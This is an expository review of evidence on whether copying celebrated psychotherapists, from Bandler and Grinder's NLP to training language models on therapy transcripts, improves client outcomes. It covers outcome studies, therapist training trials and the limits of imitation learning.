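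Such a test might succeed where credentials fail because it records what a therapist actually does, while years of practice and a good reputation are indirect signs of skill. Every therapist also faces the same clients, so nobody gains from an easy caseload. The clips show moments when a client is hostile or withdrawn, and therapists are likely to differ most in how they handle these. An ordinary session with a cooperative client may reveal very little about a therapist's skill.

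However, the Stockholm researchers also measured competence with a role-played patient, and the scores did not predict outcomes, so using a standard client is not enough by itself to make a measure predictive. The results may have differed because the Stockholm researchers scored how well therapists carried out CBT, while Anderson and colleagues scored how therapists dealt with a difficult person. The Stockholm study was also much smaller, so its result is not conclusive.

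A developer could use the test to quickly shortlist therapists before checking their outcome records, which are informative only when they cover dozens of clients. But the judges scored spoken replies, so a therapist whose voice conveys warmth and confidence might score well even if the transcript is unremarkable.

### Counting what therapists say

Human observers can score only a small number of sessions, so researchers have trained computers to score them. Ewbank, Cummins, Tablan and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the association between psychotherapy content and clinical outcomes*, analysed session transcripts from 14,899 patients who received CBT from therapists over the internet in England between 2012 and 2018. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* puts the full collection at 90,000 hours of therapy.

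A deep-learning model measured how much of each kind of content the therapists delivered. The researchers compared these amounts with reliable improvement on the PHQ-9 and a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, which patients completed before every session. According to *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, patients were more likely to improve when therapists spent more time on cognitive and behavioural techniques. The American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes* reports that more talk unrelated to therapy was associated with less improvement. In a second study, Ewbank and colleagues found that patients who expressed a wish or commitment to change were more likely to get better.

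This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from transcripts, because the words alone contained content linked to recovery. An Oxford Talks summary of a talk on the research describes the results as support for the principle that CBT's methods help patients improve. But patients also influence how a session is spent. A patient facing eviction may need to talk about housing, which leaves less time for CBT exercises, and the eviction may also slow recovery. The second study makes this concern more serious, because patients who are already committed to change probably make it easier for therapists to use the techniques.

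Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, looked at simpler skills in 2,974 recorded sessions from a university counselling centre. Their software transcribed the sessions and labelled nearly 846,000 therapist statements. It counted open questions, such as "How might you do that?", and reflections, in which the therapist restates or builds on what the client has said. It also scored each session for empathy.

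Therapists who used more open questions or more reflections had clients with slightly lower distress at the end, after adjusting for distress at the start. The standardised coefficients were 0.08 and 0.09, and both confidence intervals barely excluded zero. Clients who received more of these questions or reflections did no better than the same therapist's other clients. Baldwin and colleagues found the same pattern for the alliance. Machine-rated empathy did not predict outcomes, either between therapists or among clients of the same therapist.

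The null result for empathy may be due mostly to measurement problems. Nearly all the therapists had similar scores, so there was little variation to relate to outcomes, and the software misheard about 30% of the words. Those errors would also tend to make any real link between the other skills and outcomes look weaker. Better transcription may give stronger results, but for now these counts explain only a very small part of why some clients do better than others.

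Therapy transcripts predict clients' satisfaction much better than their improvement. *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* found that therapists' interventions and the topics of conversation together had a correlation of 0.46 with clients' satisfaction and 0.43 with their engagement, but only 0.13 with the change in their depression scores. These features therefore accounted for about 21% of the variance in satisfaction and less than 2% of the variance in symptom change. A model trained to produce conversations associated with high satisfaction could easily have little effect on clients' depression.

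Some transcript studies measure how clients respond during a session rather than whether they recover. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) used language models to score 1,573 sessions with 37 clients from the Alexander Street collection, which supplies therapy transcripts to academics. They asked how the therapist's last remark related to the client's next one. Clients disclosed slightly more about themselves and expressed more sadness and anxiety after a more empathic or exploratory remark. Each association with disclosure accounted for less than 1% of the variance.

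These results may be useful for describing how a conversation unfolds, but they don't show that the clients got better. A client who has just heard "Tell me more about your father" will naturally say something personal, whether or not it helps. Greater sadness could be a step towards recovery or a sign that the session is going badly, and without symptom scores nobody can tell which. The collection also doesn't identify the therapists, so a developer who trains on it can't check their outcome records.

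### Why a useful technique may not correlate with outcome

A deeper problem with correlating what therapists do with how clients fare is that therapists adjust their behaviour to the client. In *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998) call this responsiveness and contrast it with "ballistic" action, which runs its course regardless of what happens after it starts. If therapists use more of a technique with clients who need more of it, the technique can work well and still show no correlation with outcome.

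Imagine three clients who all start with a PHQ-9 score of 15. Each will improve by 10 points with enough help, but they need 2, 4 and 6 units of it. Each dose of a technique supplies 2 units, and the therapist judges every client's needs correctly:

| Client | Help needed | Doses given | Help received | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 units | 1 | 2 units | 10 points |
| Ben | 4 units | 2 | 4 units | 10 points |
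| Carla | 6 units | 3 | 6 units | 10 points |

These clients receive different numbers of doses of the technique but improve by the same amount, so a researcher who compares doses with improvement will find no relation, even though every one of the clients would have done worse without the technique.

The technique can even look harmful. Suppose a less perceptive therapist gives Anna and Ben one dose each and Carla two, and each missing unit of help reduces improvement by 2 points. Anna still improves by 10 points, but Ben and Carla improve by only 6. The clients who had one dose improved by an average of 8 points, while the client who had two improved by 6. The correlation between doses and improvement is now −0.5, although every dose helped.

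An experiment would show the technique's real effect. Clients like these would improve by 6 points on average if researchers gave everybody one dose, and by 10 if they gave everybody three. This is why the randomised trials of exposure are better evidence for a technique than any number of transcript correlations.

Responsiveness fits the finding that therapists who used more reflections and open questions had better outcomes, but that clients who received more of them did no better than others in the same therapist's caseload. Therapists who use these skills readily may be better in general, while each varies how much they use them according to what the client needs. Responsiveness may also help explain why alliance ratings predict outcomes better than counts of techniques do. A client who rates the alliance is judging whether the therapist's work suits them, so the rating already reflects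 their needs.

But people can use this argument to explain away almost any disappointing result, because a useless technique would also show no correlation. The argument also assumes that therapists are good at judging what clients need, and the evidence Goodyear and colleagues cite suggests that they seldom notice even when a client is getting worse. Responsiveness is therefore a good reason to distrust a correlation near zero, but not evidence that the technique works.

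It also affects what a developer should try to copy. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about 15% of therapists' statements were reflections. A model that used reflections at that rate with everyone would give Anna more than she needs and Carla too few. The model has to learn when therapists use reflections, and imitation training can teach this only if the client's need is visible in the text. Even then, the model may respond to the wrong cue, which machine-learning researchers call causal confusion.

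### What the therapist knew and the transcript doesn't show

Stiles and colleagues describe a session with Rhoda, a young student with anorexia, whose mother had gone away and left her to run the house. Her therapist suggested that the mother was overreacting to Rhoda's claims of independence, much as Rhoda had stopped eating when her family said she ate too much. Rhoda said nothing, and when the therapist tried again, Rhoda steered the conversation back to her mother. After some fumbling, the therapist dropped the point and agreed that nobody should expect a student to look after a house.

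The therapist could tell from Rhoda's silence that the interpretation had failed. In a transcript that records only words, the therapist would seem to change direction for no reason. A careful transcriber can mark the silence, but not whether Rhoda looked hurt, bored or thoughtful. Stiles and colleagues cite research in which therapists changed their wording mid-sentence as they watched the client react, and in which speakers in ordinary conversation adjusted to their listeners within hundredths of a second.

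Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026) analysed 751 sessions in *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*. They found that clients' OQ-45 scores were associated with how positive or negative the language was, which also differed for clients at risk of getting worse. They acknowledge that people also express emotion through the rhythm of speech, the face and gestures. A model trained on text might therefore learn to notice distress that a client puts into words but miss it in someone who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice.

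Other information comes from outside the session. In another of Stiles and colleagues' examples, a therapist sharply told an adolescent to take his dirty shoes off the couch, which broke a long stalemate. The explanation offered was that the boy's father had never set him any limits. The same words might drive away a client who grew up with constant criticism. A model trained on one transcript without the client's history cannot learn this difference, and might instead learn to be occasionally rude to clients regardless of their history.

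Typed therapy, like the sessions that Ewbank and colleagues studied, avoids part of this problem. The therapist and client communicate only in writing, so the therapist works from the same words that a model would see. If the developer also has every earlier session and the client's questionnaire scores, the model can be given much of the history too. Outcome-linked records of typed therapy are therefore a better source for a text chatbot than films of celebrated therapists, even if those therapists are more skilled.

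The therapist's reasons would still be missing. A therapist may ask about sleep because they suspect depression, because a supervisor suggested it, or because they need time to think, and the question looks the same in each case. Developers could ask therapists to write down their reasons after each session, but therapists who misjudge their own results may also be wrong about why they said what they did.

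## Training studies: teaching human therapists by example and by results

Training an AI on recordings of celebrated therapists would repeat, with better tools, what Richard Bandler and John Grinder tried in California in the 1970s. Bandler, a student, and Grinder, a young linguistics professor, studied famous therapists at work, largely on tape, and tried to work out how other people could get the same results. They called their method neuro-linguistic programming (NLP).

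### Copying Perls, Satir and Erickson

According to Scientific American, the therapists were Fritz Perls, who founded Gestalt therapy, the family therapist Virginia Satir and the hypnotherapist Milton Erickson. Bandler's part in the project grew out of a transcribing job. Spitzer was a psychiatrist who also ran the publishing company where Bandler worked. In his 1992 memoir, *Virginia Satir & Origins of NLP*, he recalls asking Bandler to record and transcribe a month-long workshop that Satir led in Canada. Bandler spent several months on the tapes and picked up many of Satir's voice patterns and mannerisms. He said he learned music the same way, by listening to a musician he admired until he sounded just like them.

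After Perls died, Bandler spent day after day checking transcripts against Perls's teaching films. By the end, he talked and acted so much like Perls that Spitzer several times called him Fritz by accident. While still an undergraduate, Bandler began running Gestalt groups on campus, and Grinder joined him as co-leader.

Judging by Spitzer's memoir, Bandler imitated the way Perls talked very successfully. But the memoir doesn't measure whether the people in Bandler's groups improved as much as Perls's own clients had.

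It is also uncertain how good the original therapists were. In their first book, *The Structure of Magic I* (1975), Bandler and Grinder call such therapists "charismatic superstars" and describe their work as "so amazing to watch". They quote an observer who had seen Perls reach people within minutes in front of an audience, often leaving the onlookers in tears. They were selecting therapists by reputation and showmanship, which don't show whether a person who weeps and feels transformed on stage will be less depressed a month later.

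Bandler and Grinder argued that the therapists' apparent magic had a structure that others could learn. They described it using ideas from transformational grammar, a branch of linguistics that uses rules to explain the forms of sentences. In their account, people act on a simplified model of the world, and clients feel stuck because their model leaves out options they have. For example, a child who falls out of a rocking chair may decide never to lean back in any chair. The therapist listens for signs of such gaps in the client's sentences and asks questions to fill them.

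If a father said he wanted "respect", Satir would have him pose the family to show what respect looked like to him and what each person would need to do. Spitzer sees this as a forerunner of the book's questioning technique, which uses the term "nominalization" for a noun like "respect" that stands for a process.

The question is a sensible one to ask a vague client, but its form is only part of what Satir did. In her foreword to the book, she wrote that her only tool was how she used her body, voice, eyes and hands as well as her words. Spitzer thought she was sensitive to unspoken signals because she had been deaf for several years as a child and had taught herself to lip-read. If he was right, Bandler and Grinder could learn from the tapes what Satir did with that sensitivity, but they could not acquire the sensitivity itself that way.

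Bandler and Grinder promised that anyone who used their book as they suggested would become a more effective therapist, a claim that trials could test. They said they were not promising that a book could give readers these therapists' dynamic qualities.

Researchers have hardly tested neuro-linguistic programming (NLP). King's College London's *Little evidence for NLP in healthcare* describes a systematic review that found just ten relevant studies, on problems as varied as anxiety, morning sickness and claustrophobia in MRI scanners. Only five were randomised trials. Four referred vaguely to "NLP techniques" without using a well-established procedure, and the review's lead researcher noted that NLP has no agreed definition. Britain's National Health Service nevertheless spent more than £800,000 on it between 2006 and 2009. A meta-analysis of 12 studies found an average benefit of 0.54 standard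 deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.88), but most of those studies were observational, so some of that benefit may be recovery that would have happened anyway.

This evidence is too thin to show whether NLP works. It is also a poor test of imitation, because the studies examined techniques that Bandler and Grinder's successors taught, several steps removed from Satir and Perls. If the techniques do fail, the cause could be the choice of therapists, the rules drawn from their work or the teaching. A language model trained on transcripts would skip writing down rules, which makes it more like Bandler listening through his headphones than like a reader of his book. The lesson for developers is that a copy can closely resemble the original and win a large following without anyone checking whether it helps clients.

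### Training by manual at Vanderbilt

Researchers at Vanderbilt University ran a much more careful study of teaching therapists a prescribed method. They recruited eight psychiatrists and eight psychologists in private practice, all recommended by senior colleagues, most of whom had taught them. Each therapist treated two clients as they usually did, trained for about a year while treating one client under supervision, and then treated two more clients with the new method.

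The method was time-limited dynamic psychotherapy, a treatment of up to 25 sessions that focuses on self-defeating patterns in relationships. For instance, a man who expects rejection may keep people at a distance until they give up on him. The therapist watches for the same pattern in how the client treats the therapist and talks about it as it happens.

The training changed what the therapists did. *Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy* (Henry, Strupp and colleagues, 1993) reports that they asked more open-ended questions, encouraged clients to express feelings in the session and explored the relationship between client and therapist more. A companion article with the same main title (Henry, Schacht and colleagues, 1993) reports that adherence to the manual rose by 1.85 standard deviations, a very large increase.

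Most of that rise came from one trainer's eight therapists, whose average adherence score rose from 113 to 181. The average for the other trainer's eight therapists rose from 113 to 125. The two trainers had written the manual together, used the same curriculum and showed their groups the same recorded examples.

The two trainers responded differently to the therapists' own attempts. The more successful trainer stopped the tape to ask questions such as "What were you thinking when you asked that?", set a specific task for each meeting and told therapists specifically what they had done well. The other treated the therapists as fellow experts, discussed the client in broad terms and gave more general praise. A member of the research team identified these differences afterwards by listening to 40 hours of training sessions. With only two trainers, something else about them could explain why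 one was more successful. But the comparison suggests that people learn little from good examples until someone corrects their own attempts. This may not apply to language models, which can learn to reproduce a style from examples alone.

The training also had unintended effects. Raters who did not know the study's hypotheses recorded more negative exchanges between therapists and clients afterward. These included more "complex communications", remarks that carry two messages, such as an offer of help that also implies blame. Part of the increase arose because the therapists talked more. Across the therapists as a whole, mixed messages became more frequent but did not make up a larger share of what they said.

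The change varied with how the therapists treated themselves at their worst, which they had described in a questionnaire before the training. Mixed messages fell slightly among the seven who were fairly kind to themselves even then. Among the other nine, who tended to blame or neglect themselves, mixed messages became more frequent and made up a larger share of their remarks. The four most self-critical therapists also followed the manual most closely. Henry and colleagues suggest that people who fear disapproval watch their own behaviour and try hard to comply, and that the same people may be prone to treating clients badly. This idea is plausible but unproven, because the groups are tiny. It would help explain why adherence scores barely predict outcomes.

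Such remarks may harm clients. In earlier research by the same group, *Patient and Therapist Introject, Interpersonal Process, and Differential Psychotherapy Outcome*, Henry, Schacht and Strupp (1990) found that clients blamed themselves more when their therapists made more subtly hostile and controlling statements. The therapists of clients with poor outcomes had typically behaved in ways that confirmed those clients' low opinion of themselves. However, when Critchfield, Henry and colleagues (2007) looked for similar links in cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety, they did not get the results they expected. They compared only eight clients in each of three outcome groups, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Alternatively, the harm may be specific to therapies that focus on the relationship.

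Bein, Anderson and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy*, found that clients treated after the training did no better at the end of therapy than clients treated before it. A year later, measures of how dependent clients were on other people showed some sign of benefit. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the training did not particularly help clients whom therapists usually consider unsuitable for short dynamic therapy.

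The study cannot support the conclusion that training therapists by manual is useless. With about 32 clients before training and 32 after, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the whole effect of therapy by some estimates. Bein and colleagues also reviewed the 32 later cases and judged that most of the therapists had not reached basic competence in the method, even though their adherence had risen by almost two standard deviations.

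A developer who scores an AI only on adherence could miss that gap. By that measure alone, the Vanderbilt training would have looked like a success. Raters can count how often therapists mention their relationship with the client, but the count can rise sharply even when therapists raise the subject at the wrong moments or in an accusing tone.

### Lectures, supervision and sitting in

Most therapists learn through lectures, reading and supervised work with clients. *An apprenticeship model in the training of psychotherapy students* (Brattland, Holgersen and colleagues, 2022) summarises the evidence on these methods. Coursework and reading improve what students know, but are not enough by themselves to change what students do or how their clients fare. A meta-analysis of supervision found consistently small effects on client outcomes.

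Hill, Baumann and colleagues found more encouraging results in *Is Training Effective?*, which followed 23 doctoral trainees at a university clinic for between one and three and a half years. Clients reported stronger alliances with the trainees as time went on, and better functioning in their own relationships. Following one group over time cannot show how much of this came from the training, because the trainees also grew older, saw more clients and may have received easier cases.

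Brattland and colleagues designed a trial of training that is closer to learning from exemplars, arguing that apprentices can learn parts of a craft that nobody can put into words. They planned to randomly assign 120 first-year psychology students in Norway to their normal course or to the same course plus ten weekly therapy sessions alongside working therapists. Each week, students in the second group would meet a different therapist and client, watch or join in, and then discuss the session with the therapist for 15 to 20 minutes.

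Unlike someone reading a transcript, an apprentice sees the client's face, hears the silences and can ask the therapist afterwards why they changed the subject. The trial's planned main measure is the test with filmed clients that Anderson and colleagues developed, so even a clear success would not show that the students' own clients do better. The therapists they watch are also ordinary clinic staff, so the trial tests whether students benefit from watching therapy at all, not whether they should watch the most admired practitioners.

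### Warning therapists about clients who are off track

Some clinics give therapists feedback on their clients' progress instead of showing them what to do. The client fills in a short questionnaire before each session, and software compares the scores with the usual course of recovery for people who started at a similar level. If the client falls well behind, the software warns the therapist. Some systems add a checklist of likely causes, such as a weak alliance or too little support from friends and family.

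Such warnings could help because therapists rarely notice on their own that a client is getting worse. Chow and colleagues cite several randomised trials in which routine monitoring reduced dropout and deterioration and improved outcomes.

Giving therapists feedback on their patients' progress has a small average benefit. A 2021 meta-analysis by Kim de Jong and colleagues pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found that feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations overall, and by 0.17 among patients who were off track. In a large English trial that Jaime Delgadillo and colleagues published in 2018, off-track patients finished about one point lower on the PHQ-9 when their therapists received warnings. An effect of 0.15 is about half of what a developer might gain by using records of 27 clients per therapist to select the top tenth of therapists. But a clinic can get this improvement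 with its existing therapists, and the only added cost is a questionnaire.

These trials show that feedback helps the clients whose scores the therapist sees. It is much less clear whether feedback makes therapists better with later clients. At the university centre that Goldberg and colleagues studied, therapists could see their clients' scores but did not improve on average. A study of another agency, which had a clearer system for giving therapists useful feedback, found signs that therapists improved with experience.

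This pattern makes sense because a warning shows that a client is in trouble but not why. Suppose a therapist learns that a depressed man is getting worse, asks him about it, discovers that he finds the homework humiliating, and stops assigning it. The man may well recover, partly because of the warning. But the therapist has learned mainly about this man, and the next client who falls behind may need more homework. To find out whether therapists learn anything lasting, researchers could switch the warnings off after a year and compare outcomes for the therapists' new clients with outcomes for new clients of colleagues who never received warnings.

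### Deliberate practice

Musicians and athletes seldom improve just by performing. They also practise separately, working on one weakness at a time, which the psychologist Anders Ericsson called deliberate practice. They repeat a task just beyond their current ability and use the result of each attempt to improve the next. A therapist might do this by playing a recording of an angry client, replying aloud, criticising the reply and trying again.

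Chow and colleagues looked for a link between such practice and client outcomes. They had records of 69 British therapists and their 4,580 clients. Seventeen of the therapists, who had seen 1,632 of the clients, answered a questionnaire about how they spent their time. Clients of therapists who spent more hours practising alone were less distressed at the end of therapy, after adjusting for distress at the start. The most effective quarter of therapists reported 2.8 times as many hours as the rest.

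That ratio has become a popular argument for deliberate practice, but it comes from comparing seven therapists with eight, because two of the 17 skipped the question. Practice time explained only about 0.3% of the variance in clients' final scores. The p-value of 0.037 was also calculated as though practice time varied among some 1,550 clients, when it varied only among 15 therapists. Calculated for 15 therapists, the same result would have a p-value of about 0.06, narrowly missing significance.

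The therapists estimated their own hours from memory, and the less effective ones were less likely to take part. Conscientious therapists might also practise more and get better results for reasons other than the practice. None of the specific activities in the questionnaire predicted outcomes, so the study gives little guidance on what therapists should practise.

The questionnaire asked therapists to rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant 25 activities were to improving their skills. Watching videos of master therapists averaged 4.4 and reading transcripts and case studies 4.3, compared with 8.0 for going over their own difficult cases alone and 8.4 for thinking through what to do in future sessions. These ratings are weak evidence, since they had no relation to the therapists' outcomes, but they suggest that therapists find watching experts less useful than thinking about their own clients.

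According to Brattland and colleagues, later experiments have given some support to the idea that deliberate practice improves trainees' skills, but in 2022 the evidence that it helps clients was still indirect. They also cite analyses across many fields, which found that practice made less difference to performance where conditions were unpredictable, as they are in therapy. Weaker therapists improved at the English clinic that James and colleagues studied, which is more direct evidence. But the clinic introduced skills practice together with closer supervision, and there was no comparison clinic, so the practice may not have caused the improvement.

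### Matching clients to therapists by results

Feedback and deliberate practice both try to change the therapist. In the trial at six clinics in Cleveland, Ohio, the researchers changed only which clients each therapist saw, and matched clients did better than others (Constantino, Boswell and colleagues, *Effect of Matching Therapists to Patients vs Assignment as Usual*).

Each of the 48 therapists had a record for each of the questionnaire's 12 problem areas, based on at least 15 past clients. The researchers randomly assigned new clients either to a therapist whose record suited their main problems or to a therapist chosen in the usual way, by factors such as free appointments, office location and stated specialties.

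The best match was a therapist with good records on the client's three worst problems and no poor record on anything else. Few therapists could offer that, because therapists averaged only about one and a half areas of strength out of 12. A third had none, and nobody had more than six. At the lowest level of matching, the therapist had no particular strength in the client's main problems but no poor record in any area.

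The effect size of 0.75 was for the trial's main measure, an average across all 12 areas. The effect was 0.60 for the client's worst problem and 0.50 on a separate distress questionnaire, so the benefit was not confined to the questionnaire the researchers had used to rate the therapists.

The design rules out some explanations that make outcome records hard to interpret. The same therapists treated clients in both groups, so the matched group did not simply have better therapists. Neither clients nor therapists knew who had been matched, so a client's faith in a recommended expert cannot explain the difference. The researchers gave no instructions about treatment, and they matched clients to therapists without a theory of why a therapist did well with anxious clients and poorly with people who drank too much.

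The size of the effect is harder to believe. Clients' scores on the main measure fell by an extra 0.03 points a week in the matched group, or about half a point over the 16-week trial. That is about 0.55 standard deviations of clients' starting scores (which had a standard deviation of 0.88), with a confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. An effect near the lower end of that range would be much more consistent with the small differences usually found between therapists.

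About 64% of the clients in the comparison group, who were assigned in the ordinary way, saw a therapist who met at least the lowest level of matching by chance, so the procedure made a clear difference for only a minority. For the average to rise by half a standard deviation, those clients must have gained a great deal, either by avoiding a therapist who was bad for them or by finding one who was unusually good.

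Avoiding a bad match may have mattered more than finding an excellent one. About 59% of matched clients were at the lowest level, which required only that the therapist have no poor record. The estimated effect for them was still 0.75, compared with 1.25 for the few at the highest level. If this holds up, a developer choosing therapists to copy may gain more by excluding those whose clients do badly than by searching for the best.

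The main analysis excluded 70 of the 288 people randomised, because they withdrew or never filled in a second questionnaire. If matching affected who stayed, the two groups were no longer fully comparable. Clients attended fewer than six sessions on average, so the trial is weak evidence about longer therapy. Later analyses of matching used the same trial's data, so they aren't replications.

Even if other teams confirm the result, it supports choosing therapists by their outcomes more than it supports copying them. Clients in Cleveland saw the therapists themselves, not imitations of them. The researchers never found out what had made a therapist's record good, so they could not have told a developer what to look for in the transcripts.

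## Theory: what a copying model learns and what it inherits

Language models may need less correction than the Vanderbilt therapists did to pick up a style. But imitation trains a model only to predict what the therapist said, which limits what it can learn.

### The imitation objective

In imitation training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this total as high as possible:

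training score = sum of log P(therapist's next word | conversation so far)

P is the probability the model gives to the word the therapist said, and the sum covers every word the therapist says in every transcript. The logarithm is 0 for a probability of 100%, −0.7 for 50%, and −4.6 for 1%, so the total falls most when the model gives the therapist's words a low probability. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a loss to minimise.

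*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that one general formula covers several training methods, which differ partly in how much weight they give each action. Reinforcement learning gives more weight to actions that led to better results than usual. Imitation gives every action a weight of 1 regardless of its result, so client outcomes don't appear in the formula when a model is trained to imitate therapists.

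Frequent habits therefore have a large influence. Suppose a famous therapist says "stay with that" thirty times in an hour and once asks a ten-word question that changes how the client sees her marriage. The habit contributes ninety words to the sum and the question ten.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define success in imitation as doing nearly as well as the expert, however good or bad the expert is. By this definition, a perfect copy of an ineffective therapist would be a complete success.

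Developers often check imitation training by measuring how well the model predicts demonstrations it has not seen. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that this is not enough because demonstrations contain mistakes and personal styles. It recommends also testing whether the robot can complete whole tasks. For a therapy model, the whole task is a course of treatment.

### Conversations the expert never had

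During training, the model sees only conversations that the therapist steered. With real clients, its own remarks affect what the clients say next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that small errors can then multiply. Suppose a model departs from what the therapist would have said on a fraction ε of turns when it continues the therapist's own conversations. Over T turns we might expect Tε mistakes, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst case of T²ε.

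The number can grow so fast because one mistake may lead to a conversation unlike any in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. With 50 therapist turns per session and an error rate of 1%, the model would make about one mistake every two sessions if every mistake were isolated. If it never recovered from its first mistake, about 11 of the 50 turns would be wrong on average, and about 37 in a session of 100 turns.

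For example, a client says that her sister has stopped calling, and the model clumsily suggests that the client drove her away. The client answers, "Great, so it's my fault." A tactful therapist seldom provokes that reply, so her transcripts contain few examples of how to respond to it. Choosing very skilled therapists for the model to imitate could make this problem worse, although they also see some clients who arrive angry.

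Models do behave differently when they have no human therapist to follow. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) had three general-purpose models supply the next reply in transcripts of human therapists' sessions, then conduct whole sessions with simulated clients. The researchers sorted the replies into ten types, such as asking for information or teaching a skill, and the mix differed markedly between the two situations. None of these models was a copy of a particular therapist, but the result suggests that a developer who tests a copy only on real transcripts may misjudge how it would run a session alone.

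The T² figure is a worst case. Foster and colleagues later proved that longer tasks need not require more demonstrations if the total reward at stake is fixed and the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. But Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, found that when a model can't represent the expert exactly, training it to predict the next word can amplify errors at least in proportion to length. A text model can't fully represent a therapist who also reacts to clients' faces and voices, so Rohatgi and Block's result probably applies to it.

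Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The model holds its own conversations, the expert writes what they would have said at each point, and the developer adds these answers to the training data and repeats the process. Li and colleagues tried a version of DAgger on two small models that fix software bugs, with a larger model as the expert. The small models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of a standard set of problems, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative method.

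This remedy requires an expert who can answer new questions. A developer can hire a working therapist to correct the model's conversations, but can't get corrections from one who has died, such as Fritz Perls.

A copying model could also stop when a conversation no longer resembles its training data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies what guarantees are possible for imitators that can abstain in this way. A therapy chatbot could abstain by handing the client over to a person.

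### Copying the wrong cue

In causal confusion, a model predicts the expert's decisions accurately but relies on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a model learning to drive from video that includes a dashboard light. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when it sees the light. When the model itself drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it fails to brake for pedestrians. A model that couldn't see the dashboard would have had to learn to brake when it saw pedestrians.

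Extra information can therefore improve a model's predictions but worsen its behaviour. De Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving experiment that compared two models, only one of which was given the car's recent path. That model predicted the expert's actions better, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Suppose a therapist challenges clients' beliefs only once they trust her. Clients who trust her also joke more, so a model trained to imitate her may learn to challenge clients who joke. It would then challenge a new client who jokes because he is nervous. This risk is greater when therapists respond to needs that the transcript doesn't show.

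More transcripts of the same therapist wouldn't necessarily help, because joking and trust would go together in those too. De Haan and colleagues propose two ways to find the true cause. One is to change the cue and ask the expert whether the decision would change. The other is to try out policies that rely on different cues and keep the one with the best results. This second method requires an outcome measure, which imitation doesn't use.

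Neither has solved the problem in general. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that most known cases have needed their own fix, and calls causal confusion a persistent risk in imitation learning. One case is the "copycat" problem, in which a model learns to repeat its previous action because experts often repeat theirs. Therapists often ask several questions in a row, so a model imitating them might start asking questions and not stop. Baldo and colleagues found that language models ask for information far more than human therapists do, but they suspect this comes from the models' general training as assistants.

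### Style without ability

In 2023, many developers tried to match ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this worked. Paid raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer judged about 70% of the smaller models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the smaller models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong, and training them on more examples of the same kind didn't help.

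Narrower imitation worked much better. When the researchers trained a model on about 6,000 examples of one kind of factual question, its accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's.

The models in that study were far weaker than today's, and newer research suggests that strong models can copy more than style. For *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game. One of the stronger models learned general habits such as checking its work and backtracking after a mistake. Its score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on a mathematics competition and from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions. Weaker models mostly learned to write at length.

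Researchers disagree about whether imitation prepares models for unfamiliar problems as well as reinforcement learning does. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) summarises several studies in which reinforcement learning did better, including one on medical questions where it was 8 percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar material. Hou and colleagues argue that such comparisons often use too little data for imitation. When they used as many worked mathematics solutions for imitation as for reinforcement learning, about 138,000, imitation did about as well on other kinds of reasoning, and it did better with a good mixture of sources.

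These successes depended on someone having checked the results. Ren and colleagues' main training set contained only solutions with correct answers, and low-quality solutions made models worse at many tasks. Hou and colleagues found that solutions with wrong answers could help too, perhaps because many of the steps were right. But 90% of their best mixture came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, so the copying model still received information about results indirectly, through the model it copied.

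A strong model might therefore learn a therapist's way of working as well as their voice. But transcripts of famous therapists usually come without evidence that the clients recovered, and rarely include the therapist's reasoning. Expert raters who recognise the style might also overrate the copy, much as Spitzer mistook Bandler for Perls.

### When a copy can surpass its teachers

A copying model can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict the next move in records of online chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and another on games by players rated up to 1,300. Both reached a rating of about 1,500.

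They did so only when the researchers set the "temperature" close to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time. At the normal setting, a model chooses each move, including mistakes, about as often as the players in its data did. Zhang and colleagues proved that under simplified conditions, a model at this setting can't outperform the best of those players. A low temperature works like a majority vote among the players, which removes mistakes that few of them share.

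Suppose that at some point in a session, 40% of therapists would give the best reply and 10% would make each of six different mistakes. At the normal temperature, a model trained on all of them gives the best reply 40% of the time. At a very low temperature, it always gives that reply. But if the other 60% would all make the same mistake, such as rushing to reassure the client, the low-temperature model makes that mistake every time.

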